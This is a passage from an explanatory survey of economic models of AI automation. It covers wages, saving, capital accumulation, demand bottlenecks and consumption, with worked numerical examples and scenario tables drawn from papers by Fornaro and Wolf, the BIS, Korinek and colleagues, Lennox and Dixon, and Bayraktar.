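Suppose a worker who earns $50,000 a year loses their job, spends a year retraining without pay, and then earns $50,000 a year again. With access to credit, the worker could borrow against future pay and spread the loss over many years, but without credit or savings, they have to absorb it all in one year. The employer ignores this hardship when it compares the wages it saves with the cost of the machine, so it automates too much.

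In Beraja and Zorzi's model, even a monopolist automates too much, because it ignores the hardship of the people it lays off. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's *The AI Layoff Trap*, a monopolist automates the amount that maximizes its own profit, because it bears all the lost sales. A government would slow automation in Beraja and Zorzi's model to protect displaced workers, but in *The AI Layoff Trap* it would do so even if it cared only about profits.

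Lending to displaced workers would address the cause of the problem Beraja and Zorzi describe. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that the externality in their model persists even when credit markets work perfectly. However, the model covers a single period, so workers have no future pay to borrow against. Over several years, a worker who could borrow would cut spending by less, which would reduce both ℓ and the gap.

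The externality would be easiest to detect in industries with many competing firms, where profits should fall even as mass layoffs cut costs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of financial companies. In March 2026 they wrote that job losses had not yet been large or fast enough to produce this pattern, and they presented their result as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis.

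## How lower wages can reduce saving, work and long-run investment

People put part of their wages into pensions and other savings, which help finance the economy's machines and buildings. If automation lowers wages, it can therefore reduce investment years later, even at full employment. In several economic models, automation shrinks the economy or slows its growth in this way, without a shortfall in spending.

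### Saving out of wages

In an overlapping-generations model, people work and save when they are young and live on their savings when they are old. The young have no income except wages, so future capital depends on what they earn now. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, credit a 2012 paper by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff with showing how displacing workers can weaken later capital formation by cutting their income and capacity to save.

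Seth Benzell and colleagues developed the argument in *Robots Are Us* (2015), which Imas summarises in the essay on negative growth. Their economy has high-tech workers, who write computer code, and low-tech workers, who provide personal services that no machine can provide. Firms make goods with code and physical capital. Code builds up over time:

code next period = the part of today's code that survives + newly written code

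In this model, technology improves when more old code survives. This first causes a boom, because programmers' work stays useful for longer and firms pay more for it. The young earn more and save more, so the capital stock grows. But the surviving code eventually competes with new code, so programmers' pay falls. Some of them move into services, and pay falls there too. The next generation then saves less, which leaves firms with fewer machines and pushes wages down further.

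In one simulation, the young save a fifth of their wages and the share of code that survives rises from zero to 70%. National income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting point. The capital stock ends up 65% lower and wages 25% lower. People alive when the technology arrives gain from it, but long-run welfare falls by 16.5%, leaving their descendants worse off.

When the saving rate is 85% instead of 20%, the same technology makes people permanently better off. Imas also points out that each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which would give governments and pension funds time to notice a shortage of capital and respond. The simulation therefore shows that better technology can leave later generations poorer, but it is a weak basis for a forecast.

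### Who pays for the machines

The effect on capital depends on who saves. Suppose that in the task-based economy described earlier, people finance capital only by saving a fixed share of wages. Capital is then proportional to the wage bill, (1 − J)Y, where J is the share of tasks that machines do and Y is output. If AI raises J from 0.40 to 0.43, the ratio of capital to output falls by 5%, because wages fall from 0.60 to 0.57 of output.

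In Fornaro and Wolf's model, by contrast, owners finance all the capital and invest until it earns a fixed return, so the same advance in AI raises the ratio by 7.5%.

The table compares the long-run results at full employment. Both economies start with Fornaro and Wolf's numbers, including a worker who costs about 1.3 times as much as the machine.

| Source of capital | Capital per unit of output | Output | Capital stock | Wages | Total consumption |
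|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of wages | −5.0% | −2.8% | −7.6% | −7.6% | −0.8% |
| Owners who invest until they earn a fixed return | +7.5% | +6.7% | +14.7% | +1.4% | +3.4% |

Firms still choose to automate in the first case because a worker costs about 6% more than a machine, even though machines have become scarcer and more expensive. Each machine earns 13% more than before, which would normally attract new investment. Imas explains that in a model where people live forever, the higher return would encourage them to save more until the shortage disappeared. In an overlapping-generations model, however, the young can save only out of their wages, which have fallen.

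A large enough cost saving would outweigh the loss of capital. If capital is financed from wages, output would rise if a worker originally cost more than about 2.2 times as much as the machine, and wages would rise if the worker cost more than about 5.9 times as much.

Most economies lie between these extremes, since both workers and owners save. If workers save a share s of their wages, owners save a share q of their income, and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year, the long-run ratio is

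K/Y = [s(1 − J) + qJ] / δ

Saving here includes money set aside to replace worn-out machines. Automation raises capital per unit of output if q is larger than s and lowers it if q is smaller. Nicholas Kaldor connected total saving to the division of income between wages and profits in 1955.

This makes it hard to combine the overlapping-generations argument with the slump described earlier. Owners save too much in Fornaro and Wolf's slump, whereas in *Robots Are Us* the owners of capital are retired and spend what they have, so the economy saves too little. The same dollar of profit cannot cause both problems, although a country might have one after the other or have some owners of each kind.

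The remedies also differ. Imas notes that a government would want to give money to people who will spend it if demand collapses, but to people who will save it if capital is short. Imas favours wider ownership of capital, for example through a national fund that pays dividends to every citizen, because it would give households both an income to spend and an asset. Citizens could not sell their stakes, since some would otherwise end up with neither wages nor capital.

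### When automation can pay for itself

Edhan and Hellman ask when automation could continue without any saving by workers. Their economy has physical capital, human labour and what they call artificial labour, meaning AI and robots that do a worker's job but that people can own and multiply like machines. Each source of income has its own fixed saving rate. Automation reaches "breakaway" when

saving from capital income + saving from artificial-labour income ≥ the investment that further automation requires

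Suppose that output is 100, further automation requires investment of 25, owners save half their income and workers save a tenth of theirs. If owners receive 40 and workers 60, owners save 20 and workers save 6. Their combined saving of 26 covers the investment, but owners' saving alone would not. If automation raises owners' income to 52 and cuts wages to 46, output falls to 98, but owners save 26, which is enough to fund the investment without workers' saving.

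Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen in their model. An advance in automation can make the process easier to finance even if it lowers total output, as long as it moves enough income to owners. The overlapping-generations economy gets stuck because falling wages cut off the supply of capital. In Edhan and Hellman's model, a fall in wages can instead remove the need for workers' savings, although a very rapid advance might still cut wages before owners could finance the rest of the transition.

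What happens to pay along the way depends on how easily artificial labour substitutes for people. Edhan and Hellman combine the two in a weighted average,

M = [(1 − β)AL^ρ + βΛ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where β is the share of tasks that AI does, L is human labour, Λ is artificial labour and A measures how much AI helps people with their remaining tasks. The number ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes people easier to replace. Adding artificial labour always increases owners' saving, but it raises workers' total income when ρ is low and reduces it when ρ is high. Close to full automation, total labour income can shrink because few jobs remain, while the average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises.

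Breakaway guarantees that owners have enough money to keep investing. Because the model's saving rates are fixed, owners also keep saving whether or not anybody will want the products. This assumption does not hold in demand-based growth models.

### Lower pay and fewer hours

Lower wages can also reduce output by making work less worthwhile. A small model of a competitive economy shows that this can happen even when firms make no mistakes and nothing obstructs trade.

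Suppose that workers and machines together produce 100, split equally between wages and owners' income. The number of machines is fixed, and workers own none of them. A new technology then allows machines to produce goods on their own. Let x be what a machine can produce alone, as a multiple of what it initially earns working alongside people. Owners use the technology only if x is above 1. They then move machines out of the old workplaces until the remaining ones earn x times as much as before. Workers there have fewer machines, so their wage drops to 1/x of its old level.

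People respond by working less. Suppose that they start at half of the hours they could possibly work, and would stop altogether if their wage halved. With a simple supply curve that fits both points, hours fall to 2 − x times their old level, which gives

output = 50(2/x − 1) + 50x

The first part is the wage bill and the second is owners' income.

| Productivity of machines alone (x) | Wage, % of old level | Hours, % of old level | Wage bill | Owners' income | Output |
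|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 83 | 80 | 33 | 60 | 93 |
| 1.41 | 71 | 59 | 21 | 71 | 91 |
| 1.7 | 59 | 30 | 9 | 85 | 94 |
| 2.0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Output is lowest, almost 9% below its old level, when people still work more than half their old hours. It then returns to its old level of 100 when the last worker leaves. The entire fall comes from people working less. If they worked the same hours whatever the wage, output would rise from the start and reach 106 when x was 1.41.

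The depth and timing of the decline in output depend on how strongly people respond to pay. If they initially worked 17% of their possible hours and would all stop after a 17% wage cut, output would keep falling until automation was complete and would end up 40% lower. That would require a workforce extraordinarily sensitive to pay. A technology that arrived with x already above 2 would cause none of the decline shown in the table.

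Lower GDP is also a poor measure of welfare here, because people who work less gain free time. If the supply curve measures what an hour of that time is worth to them, workers at the lowest point of the table lose the equivalent of about 12, while owners gain about 21. Owners could compensate the workers in full and still gain, though the model doesn't require this. The free time is worth much less if people stop working because the pay no longer covers food and rent. If a legal minimum wage stops pay from falling, people without work may want jobs but be unable to find them.

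The model holds the number of machines fixed, which limits how far ahead its results apply. At the lowest point of the table, each machine earns 41% more than before, and owners would normally respond by building more.

### A shrinking market for new products

Long-run growth depends on new products and methods as well as the quantity of machines. Firms pay for research because they expect to sell the results, so a change in who can afford them may also change how much firms innovate.

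Gries and Naudé (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, added AI to a standard model in which growth comes from inventing new varieties of product. They allowed weak demand to limit growth, whereas such models usually assume that buyers will absorb whatever the economy can supply. They argued that stagnating demand, perhaps due to labour's declining share of income, would reduce innovation and growth.

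Gries and Naudé wanted to explain why advances in AI had brought neither mass unemployment nor a productivity boom. In 2018 unemployment in many rich countries was historically low, but wages and productivity were growing slowly and inequality was rising. US labour productivity had grown by an average of 1.8% a year since 2010, compared with 2.5% in the 1990s. They report that their model matches this pattern under certain assumptions about how easily AI replaces human labour. The same pattern would also appear if companies were slow to adopt AI, a possibility they discuss in their survey of the literature. Data from before 2018 therefore cannot show that demand was the constraint.

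A simplified calculation shows why firms' expectations about future sales matter so much:

value of a new product = profit margin × first-year sales / (interest rate + rate of obsolescence − growth of sales)

Firms develop the product if this value at least covers the development cost. Take a product with first-year sales of 10, a profit margin of 20% and a 10% chance each year of becoming obsolete, and suppose the interest rate is 4%. If the firm expects sales to grow by 2% a year, the product is worth 2/0.12, or about 16.7. If it expects them to shrink by 2% a year, the product is worth 2/0.16, or 12.5. An invention that costs 15 to develop is therefore profitable only in the first case, although first-year sales are the same in both. Cutting the interest rate to zero would raise the value in the second case back to 16.7.

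A decision of this kind is central to *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation for central banks. Rungcharoenkitkul argues that large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes into investment and may leave AI innovators with a shrinking consumer market.

Consumption can stagnate in this way even while the economy grows. If output grew by 3% a year for 20 years, it would end up 81% higher. But if investment rose from 25% to 60% of output over the same period, total consumption would be about 4% lower than at the start.

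The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* contains simulations from Rungcharoenkitkul's framework. In the model, AI can take over a rising share of tasks, and the two groups of people, workers and capital owners, spend different fractions of any extra money. Firms look ahead when deciding whether to invest in further innovation and automation. The labour share and the natural rate of interest before advanced AI match existing data and estimates, while profit margins, product turnover and how long an innovation stays profitable follow standard benchmarks. The four scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can do and how much innovation depends on consumer demand.

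| Scenario | Output growth | Labour share | Natural rate of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Falls less than in the demand bottleneck, if at all | Stays at its old level |
| Limited productivity boost | Rises by a constant amount | Falls less than in the demand bottleneck, if at all | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rises |
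| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below 2% | Falls, but less than with transformative AI | Rises, then drops below its old level |

In the demand bottleneck scenario, automation at first speeds up growth, as it does in the more optimistic scenarios. Workers then spend less, which makes the next innovation less profitable, so firms stop automating before AI has taken over all the tasks it could do. Because the technology stops spreading, workers keep some of their income, and the labour share falls by less than in the transformative scenario.

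In the bottleneck, potential output itself grows more slowly because the economy never develops part of the capacity it could have had. This differs from Fornaro and Wolf's slump, in which machines and people stand idle. It also differs from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's race, where firms ignore the customers they take from one another and automate too much. Firms in the BIS scenario also lose customers through automation, but they expect the weaker market and eventually automate less.

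Growth could stall even if consumer demand is strong. The BIS cites work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output depends on the slowest task, so rapid progress in automated tasks adds little while people still do other essential work. Pay might help to distinguish this bottleneck from a demand bottleneck. If essential human work were the constraint, people who could do it would become more valuable, whereas in a demand bottleneck, weak wage income holds growth back.

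The simulations do not establish which scenario is most likely. A key difference between explosive growth and the bottleneck is how much innovation relies on consumer demand, which the BIS varies by assumption. It acknowledges that the extent of this reliance is still uncertain, as is how quickly competition will reduce AI companies' margins and how quickly AI products will become obsolete. It also says that displacement on the scale needed to test the argument has not yet happened.

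### Investment when few people consume

Imas tells a parable about an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, who eat only fish and coconuts. Workers spend everything they earn, while each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and may be better off, because fish have become cheaper. When machines take over the groves too, the workers have no income. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so they have no reason to build more machines.

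Imas's numerical example with investment applies when interest rates cannot fall far enough. Output is initially 100, of which firms invest 15 to maintain a capital stock worth three years' output. Workers and owners spend the same fractions of extra income as in the example without investment, which implies that households also spend 23 whatever their income. After the same fall in the labour share, to 5%, households would spend only 23.5 out of an income of 100, plus the fixed 23. Investment would have to rise from 15 to 53.5 to keep output at 100. If firms continue to invest only 15% of output, output settles at

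23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) ≈ 37

The capital stock shrinks in the same proportion. Unlike the BIS scenario, this is a lasting spending shortfall.

The island result depends on the owners having had enough of everything; their small number is not a problem in itself. Ten people who each spend $10 million provide the same total revenue as 10,000 people who each spend $10,000, though they will buy different things. Imas uses lighting as an example of a want that people can satisfy. Its real price fell by a factor of about 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people did not buy 40,000 times as much, so it became a tiny part of the economy. They spent the savings on other goods, including air conditioning and foreign travel that earlier generations had never imagined. A reader of the essay added that somebody has to make the automatic coconut harvesters, so wages would continue until machines did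 that work too.

If machines made other machines, investment could grow without a large population of consumers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of this situation and concludes that fully automated production would greatly raise the growth rate while lowering the labour share. The consumer market could still grow even if most output were invested. For example, if such an economy grew by 5% a year and its owners always consumed a fifth of output, their consumption would also grow by 5% a year and double about every 14 years.

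The market shrinks only while the investment share is rising fast enough to outweigh growth in output, and that share can't rise above 100%. In the earlier example, where the share rose from 25% to 60% over 20 years, consumption would start growing by 3% a year as soon as the share stopped rising. A firm could wait for that recovery if its product would still sell in 25 years, but not if its AI model would be obsolete in two. This is one reason the speed of obsolescence matters so much to the BIS result. If enough firms give up during the transition, automation stalls and the economy may never reach the period of faster consumption growth.

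Owners must also be willing to finance the transition. They may do so because they want to consume more later or, like Fornaro and Wolf's capitalists, because they enjoy being rich. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes how this willingness could sustain itself. As owners become wealthier, they save a larger share of their income, which lowers the return they require and makes more investment worthwhile. High asset prices can then support a move towards a much larger capital stock. But the economy can also settle at a low capital stock, and a loss of confidence during the transition can cause a crash that returns it there.

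The BIS estimates that the five largest operators of AI data centres will spend over $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2025 and 2026. Their commitments are growing faster than their earnings and free cash flow, and some of the companies are borrowing to cover the difference.

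## Why automation may raise capital, output and consumption

Economists who expect automation to make people richer usually start from the return on capital, which rises when machines can do more kinds of work. Owners respond by building more machines, which pushes the return back towards its old level. By then the economy produces more, and the tasks that only people can do are worth more because people have more equipment to work with. Wages may dip at first, but they recover as capital grows.

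Nearly all the models behind this argument assume full employment or leave out the possibility of weak spending. They can therefore show whether automation lowers consumption when everything produced is sold, but not whether a spending shortfall would stop the boom from starting.

### A worked example

In Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example, AI raises J from 0.40 to 0.43. The version here instead assumes that everyone who wants a job has one throughout. Output starts at 100 and the capital stock at 195, and capital earns its owners 5.5% a year after wear and tear. The numbers below are calculations from the paper's production function and parameters.

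Before anyone has built a new machine, output rises only to 100.6. Workers now receive 57% of it, so the wage bill drops from 60 to 57.3. Owners receive the other 43%, which raises the return on capital:

return = J × output / capital − fraction of capital that wears out each year

= 0.43 × 100.6 / 195 − 0.15 = 7.2%

Owners who were content with a 5.5% return now have a reason to build more capital. Each extra 1% of capital raises output by about 0.43%, and the return falls as the stock grows. The stock stops growing when the return falls to the lowest level savers will accept.

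| Return on capital | Capital stock | Output | Wage bill | Total consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5%, before automation | 195 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| 7.2%, no new capital | 195 | 100.6 | 57.3 | 71.3 |
| 5.9% | 217 | 105.3 | 60.0 | 72.7 |
| 5.7% | 219 | 105.8 | 60.3 | 72.9 |
| 5.5% | 224 | 106.7 | 60.8 | 73.1 |
| 4.7% | 240 | 110.0 | 62.7 | 74.0 |

Consumption here is what remains after owners replace worn-out machines. It is lower while they are also adding new ones.

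If savers accept the old return of 5.5%, the wage bill rises by 1.4%, as in the earlier comparison with saving out of wages. Automation itself adds only 0.6 to output, and the new machines add the other 6.1. If savers accept 4.7%, the long-run return in Fornaro and Wolf's full-employment case, wages rise by 4.5%. If they require more than about 5.9%, wages end up lower than before automation.

Even in the favourable case, workers may wait years for the gain. The wage bill returns to 60 only after the capital stock has grown by 11%. If owners kept their consumption at its old level and invested all their extra income, this growth would take about eight years, and the capital stock would reach 224 after about 12. In Fornaro and Wolf's full-employment simulation, workers' consumption also falls at first and later rises above its starting point.

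### When average wages must rise

The row with an unchanged return illustrates a general result. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) proved that under certain conditions better technology of any kind must raise the average wage. They compare long-run states of an economy in which firms compete fully, doubling all inputs doubles output, and the interest rate stays constant.

With one type of good and one type of worker, the proof is short. Workers receive whatever is left after firms have paid for capital:

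wage bill = output − (r + δ) × capital

Here r is the interest rate and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. A better technology raises output from the same inputs. Firms then add machines, but each additional machine costs exactly what it adds to output, so adding it does not reduce workers' income. All of the direct gain from the technology therefore goes to wages. In the example, output rises by 6.7, of which 5.9 pays for the extra machines and 0.8 goes to workers, so labour's share of output falls even though wages rise.

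If the technology also pushes up the interest rate, owners earn more on all their capital, including the machines they already had:

rise in wage bill = direct gain in output − rise in r × capital

With a capital stock of about 200, each additional percentage point of interest costs workers about 2. An increase of 0.4 points would cancel their gain of 0.8.

For an economy that makes many goods, Caselli and Manning prove that the average real wage rises if they also assume that investment goods, such as machines and buildings, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. They cite data showing that investment goods have become relatively cheaper. Without this assumption, they can still prove that at least one type of worker gains, but most workers could lose. If people can move freely between occupations, all wages rise together.

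The proof also fails if firms gain more power to raise prices above costs, or if production comes to depend on something scarce other than labour. Caselli and Manning give the example of robots that need a rare mineral, in which case the mineral's owners could collect the gains. The assumption of a constant interest rate matters more for the argument about AI than these exceptions do, because automation directly increases the demand for capital.

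### When the return stays high

A constant long-run return on capital makes sense if the economy behaves like one family that lives forever. Such a family saves until the return equals its discount rate, which measures its impatience. The supply of capital is then perfectly elastic, meaning that any amount is available at that return.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, replace this family with households that build up fortunes and occasionally lose them. A household might lose its wealth because a business fails or because someone dies without passing anything on. Since wealth keeps disappearing in this way, people will hold a larger total stock of capital only if it earns a permanently higher return. In the basic model,

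return − discount rate = p × σ × net capital share

where p is the chance each year that a household loses its wealth, σ measures how strongly households prefer steady consumption over time, and the net capital share is capital's share of income after depreciation. Suppose p is 4% and σ is 2. If automation raises the net capital share from 20% to 25%, the gap between the return and the discount rate widens from 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points.

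Owners therefore keep part of the productivity gain as a higher return, and the economy builds less capital than it would at the old return. Wages can stagnate or fall even in the long run. In the calibrated model of Moll and colleagues, savers supply about 5% more capital when the return rises by 0.1 percentage points. With that response, the return in the worked example settles at 5.7%, and the wage bill rises by 0.5% instead of 1.4%. If savers responded half as strongly, wages would be roughly unchanged.

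Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' whole wealth, including shares, businesses and the effect of borrowing to invest, has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980. US government bond yields have fallen over the same period, but they argue that the broader return is the one that matters for a theory of rising returns. When they simulate the automation of routine jobs since 1980, real wages fall at the bottom and in the middle of the distribution, while income becomes more concentrated at the top. The simulated rise in concentration is about three quarters as large as the measured rise. However, they chose the amount of automation to match the fall in the US labour share, so if other causes contributed to that fall, automation explains less of the rise in inequality.

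The worked example has a single burst of automation, after which capital can catch up. If automation continues, capital has to keep growing fast enough. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) contains a model of this race in which, in the long run,

wage growth = (growth of capital − rate at which human tasks disappear) / substitution elasticity

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. When capital grows by 4% a year, wages rise if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 3% a year but fall if it shrinks by 6%, eventually to a floor set by the productivity of machines.

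The rates of capital accumulation and automation may affect each other. Acemoglu (2024) points out in *Capital and Wages* that the standard link from more capital to higher wages holds only if the extra capital doesn't change which technologies firms develop and use. Abundant computing power, for example, could encourage firms to look for more human tasks to automate.

### Three scenarios for 2030

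*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) applies these ideas to the United States. It is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. The paper separates cognitive workers, who hold management, professional, sales and office jobs and make up 62% of employment, from all other workers. AI either takes over cognitive tasks or makes people faster at them. Workers who lose cognitive jobs search for new ones, mostly in other occupations, where their old skills are less useful.

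The scenarios differ in what AI can do, how widely firms use it and how disruptive it is for workers. Korinek and colleagues do not assign them probabilities. The table gives results for the start of 2030.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work in which AI replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
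| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

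In the extreme scenario, GDP is almost a third higher than without AI, but workers as a group earn about the same. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower than without AI, while pay in other jobs, where labour has become scarce, is 34% higher.

Faster research contributes little to growth by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been, because research still depends on physical work and its benefits build up slowly. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, since they leave out some of the ways better research could lead to more automation.

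How much workers gain depends heavily on the supply of capital. In their central case, Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in the price of renting a machine, but they also try other values.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | Average wage, substantial scenario | Average wage, extreme scenario | GDP, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
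| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% | +21.3% |
| 3% | +2.1% | +9.7% | +32.4% |
| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% | +37.2% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% | +43.3% |

GDP rises in every row, but the average wage falls if capital responds weakly. In one especially unfavourable combination, AI is as capable as in the substantial scenario and as disruptive as in the extreme one, and capital supply is at its weakest. GDP is then 7.2% higher, but keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take 84% of that gain.

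How quickly wages adjust affects unemployment more than output. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, they would fall by 42% and overall unemployment would be 3.1%. If they closed half the gap only every seven years, they would end up 2.8% higher than without AI, but unemployment would reach 15.2%. GDP would be 37% higher in the first case and 29% higher in the second.

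Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their central assumption about capital implies more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They justify the assumption by noting that investors worldwide finance computing equipment and that companies can build it in a year or two.

By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, the extra 13.8% of capital in the substantial scenario is worth almost half a year of GDP, since the model's capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP. Building it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 would require extra investment of more than a tenth of GDP every year. The extreme scenario would require extra investment of about half of GDP every year, far more than the additional output AI provides over the period. Without enormous funding from abroad, consumption would have to fall steeply during the build-up.

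Korinek and colleagues don't calculate how consumption would change. They leave open how the economy divides its output between consumption and investment, partly because foreigners might finance some of the capital. The scenarios therefore support the claim that automation can raise output and capital, but not that households would consume more by 2030.

### Why consumption rises less than output

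*Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (Lennox and Dixon, 2026) does calculate consumption, using a model of Australia with 45 industries and 97 occupations built at the Centre of Policy Studies (CoPS) in Melbourne. For each task, a firm chooses the cheapest of three options, which are a person alone, a person assisted by AI, or equipment running AI. The usefulness of AI varies by task, and its average in each occupation comes from Australian government scores of how far AI could assist or replace workers.

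After roughly two decades, GDP is 29.8% higher and household consumption 16.2% higher. People use AI to help with 46.7% of the tasks they used to do alone, while equipment takes over 9.1%. About a third of the GDP gain comes directly from higher productivity at individual tasks. The rest comes from additional capital and from workers and other resources moving to different uses.

Consumption grows much less than GDP because investment takes a larger share of output. In an April version of *Generative AI and Occupational Change in Australia* (2026), Lennox and Dixon report that investment rises from 34.5% to 40.7% of GDP. If GDP grows from 100 to 130, investment grows from 34.5 to about 53, which uses about 18 of the 30 units of extra output. The rest of GDP grows from 65.5 to 77, or by about 17.5%. This is close to the reported rise in consumption, although the calculation ignores changes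 in relative prices.

Investment stays permanently higher because a larger stock of equipment needs more replacement each year. GDP includes spending on that replacement, so it overstates the improvement in living standards. Lennox and Dixon therefore measure welfare by consumption.

The size of the gain is uncertain. It roughly doubles when Lennox and Dixon assume that AI brings very large savings on more tasks. The direction of the result also depends on how they treat saving. They fix the return on capital and assume that a single household, representing the whole country, saves whatever is needed to keep it there, so neither savings nor customers can run short in the model.

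### When workers pay for the machines

In Yango (2026), *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, workers save for retirement, and their savings must finance the capital. *Robots Are Us* has the same basic structure, but there better technology eventually lowers wages, saving and the capital stock. Yango gets a more favourable result because AI raises wages in the main version of the model, so the young have more to save.

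An advance in AI increases the demand for capital and raises returns, especially on AI capital. Firms shift investment from ordinary equipment to AI, and output jumps, then gradually returns to normal as the advance fades. Longer lives lower returns, because people save more for retirement and capital becomes plentiful. An ageing population could therefore supply some of the capital that automation requires.

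Whether AI raises wages depends on how easily firms can substitute it for labour, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. Yango proves that AI raises wages when this elasticity is below a threshold and lowers them when it is above. In a simplified economy where the quantity of ordinary capital is fixed and its share of income is always one third, the threshold is 3. Wages then fall only if a 1% fall in the cost of AI relative to labour leads firms to use over 3% more AI per worker.

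Yango finds that the threshold in the full model lies well above standard estimates and calls a reversal of the wage result empirically implausible. But those estimates describe technology that firms have used so far. AI that could do most jobs without help would be easier to substitute for people, so the elasticity could rise as the technology improves. The threshold does not depend on whether savers or spenders receive the income, because the model has no lasting division between the two.

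### Savings that always find a use

These models differ in who saves and how much capital becomes available, but only Fornaro and Wolf's allows spending to fall short of what the economy can produce.

| Model | Who saves | Supply of capital | Cause of unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caselli and Manning | Not specified | Unlimited at a fixed return | None |
| Moll and colleagues | All households, some of which lose their wealth | Rises with the return | None |
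| Korinek and colleagues | Not specified | Rises with the return | Job search and slow wage adjustment |
| Lennox and Dixon | One household for the whole country | Unlimited at a fixed return | None |
| Yango | Workers, for retirement | Limited by what workers save | None |
| Fornaro and Wolf | Capitalists only | Unlimited at the return the central bank sets | Too little spending |

Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has high unemployment, but they say explicitly that their model cannot produce further layoffs caused by unemployed people spending less. Moll and colleagues' model includes large differences in wealth, but total saving and output do not depend on how that wealth is distributed. They accept this unrealistic simplification because it makes the mathematics manageable.

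The worked example shows how much this omission can matter. With the return at 5.5% and output at 106.7, firms can sell everything they produce only if owners consume 12.3 a year, about 15% more than before automation. The capitalists in Fornaro and Wolf's model would choose to consume only 11.0, and the shortfall of 1.3 produces the slump described earlier. If the return falls to 4.7%, firms hold more capital and spend 36.0 replacing it instead of 33.6, capitalists consume 11.3, and firms can sell their full output of 110.

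## One model that produces both outcomes

The models described so far differ in who saves, how quickly prices adjust and what the technology can do, so comparing them doesn't show which assumption determines the result. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, gets both outcomes from one set of equations by changing seven numbers. Automation lowers long-run consumption and the capital stock in the adverse case and raises both in the growth case.

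The July 2026 paper revises Bayraktar's May paper, *The Demand Externality of Automation*. In both versions, prices clear every market, so the adverse case involves no spending shortfall.

### Households that cannot insure their pay

Each household is either low-skilled or high-skilled. Before automation, the two groups are the same size, and high-skilled workers earn 1.67 times as much as low-skilled workers. Bayraktar takes this ratio from the earnings of Americans with a bachelor's degree and those who finished only high school.

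Households move between the two groups at random. They cannot borrow or buy insurance against losing a high-skilled job, so they save while their pay is high and draw on those savings when it drops. Economists call this precautionary saving. It matters a great deal to these households because an extra unit of consumption becomes four times as valuable when their consumption halves.

A household's wealth changes according to its budget:

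change in wealth = return × wealth + pay − consumption

The savings of all households together make up the economy's capital stock, K. Firms combine it with L, the total amount of work done by people and by the machines that have replaced them:

Y = Z × K^0.36 × L^0.64

Here Y is output and Z is a general productivity term.

### What automation changes

A single index, a, measures how intensively firms use the technology. It starts at zero and is not a percentage of jobs. A rise in the index affects productivity, people's paid work, total work done, how fast capital wears out and the chance of moving between skill groups.

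| | Adverse case | Growth case |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, Z | e^(0.18a) | e^(0.40a) |
| Paid work per low-skilled worker | e^(−3.20a) | e^(−1.50a) |
| Work done per low-skilled worker, including by machines | e^(−2.50a) | e^(−0.70a) |
| Paid work per high-skilled worker | e^(0.35a) | e^(0.70a) |
| Work done per high-skilled worker, including by machines | e^(0.55a) | e^(1.00a) |
| Fraction of capital that wears out each year | 0.06 + 0.25a | 0.06 + 0.02a |
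| Cost of adopting automation | 0.01a + 0.26a² | 0.01a + 1.50a² |
| Rate of moving from low to high skill | 0.5e^(−0.75a) | the same |
| Rate of moving from high to low skill | 0.5e^(0.75a) | the same |

In the adverse case, the productivity term would raise output by 20% at an index of 1. That is more than the 15% gain in labour productivity that Goldman Sachs expects from full adoption of generative AI in developed countries, so the adverse case does not depend on an unusually pessimistic assumption about productivity. In the growth case, the term would raise output by 49%.

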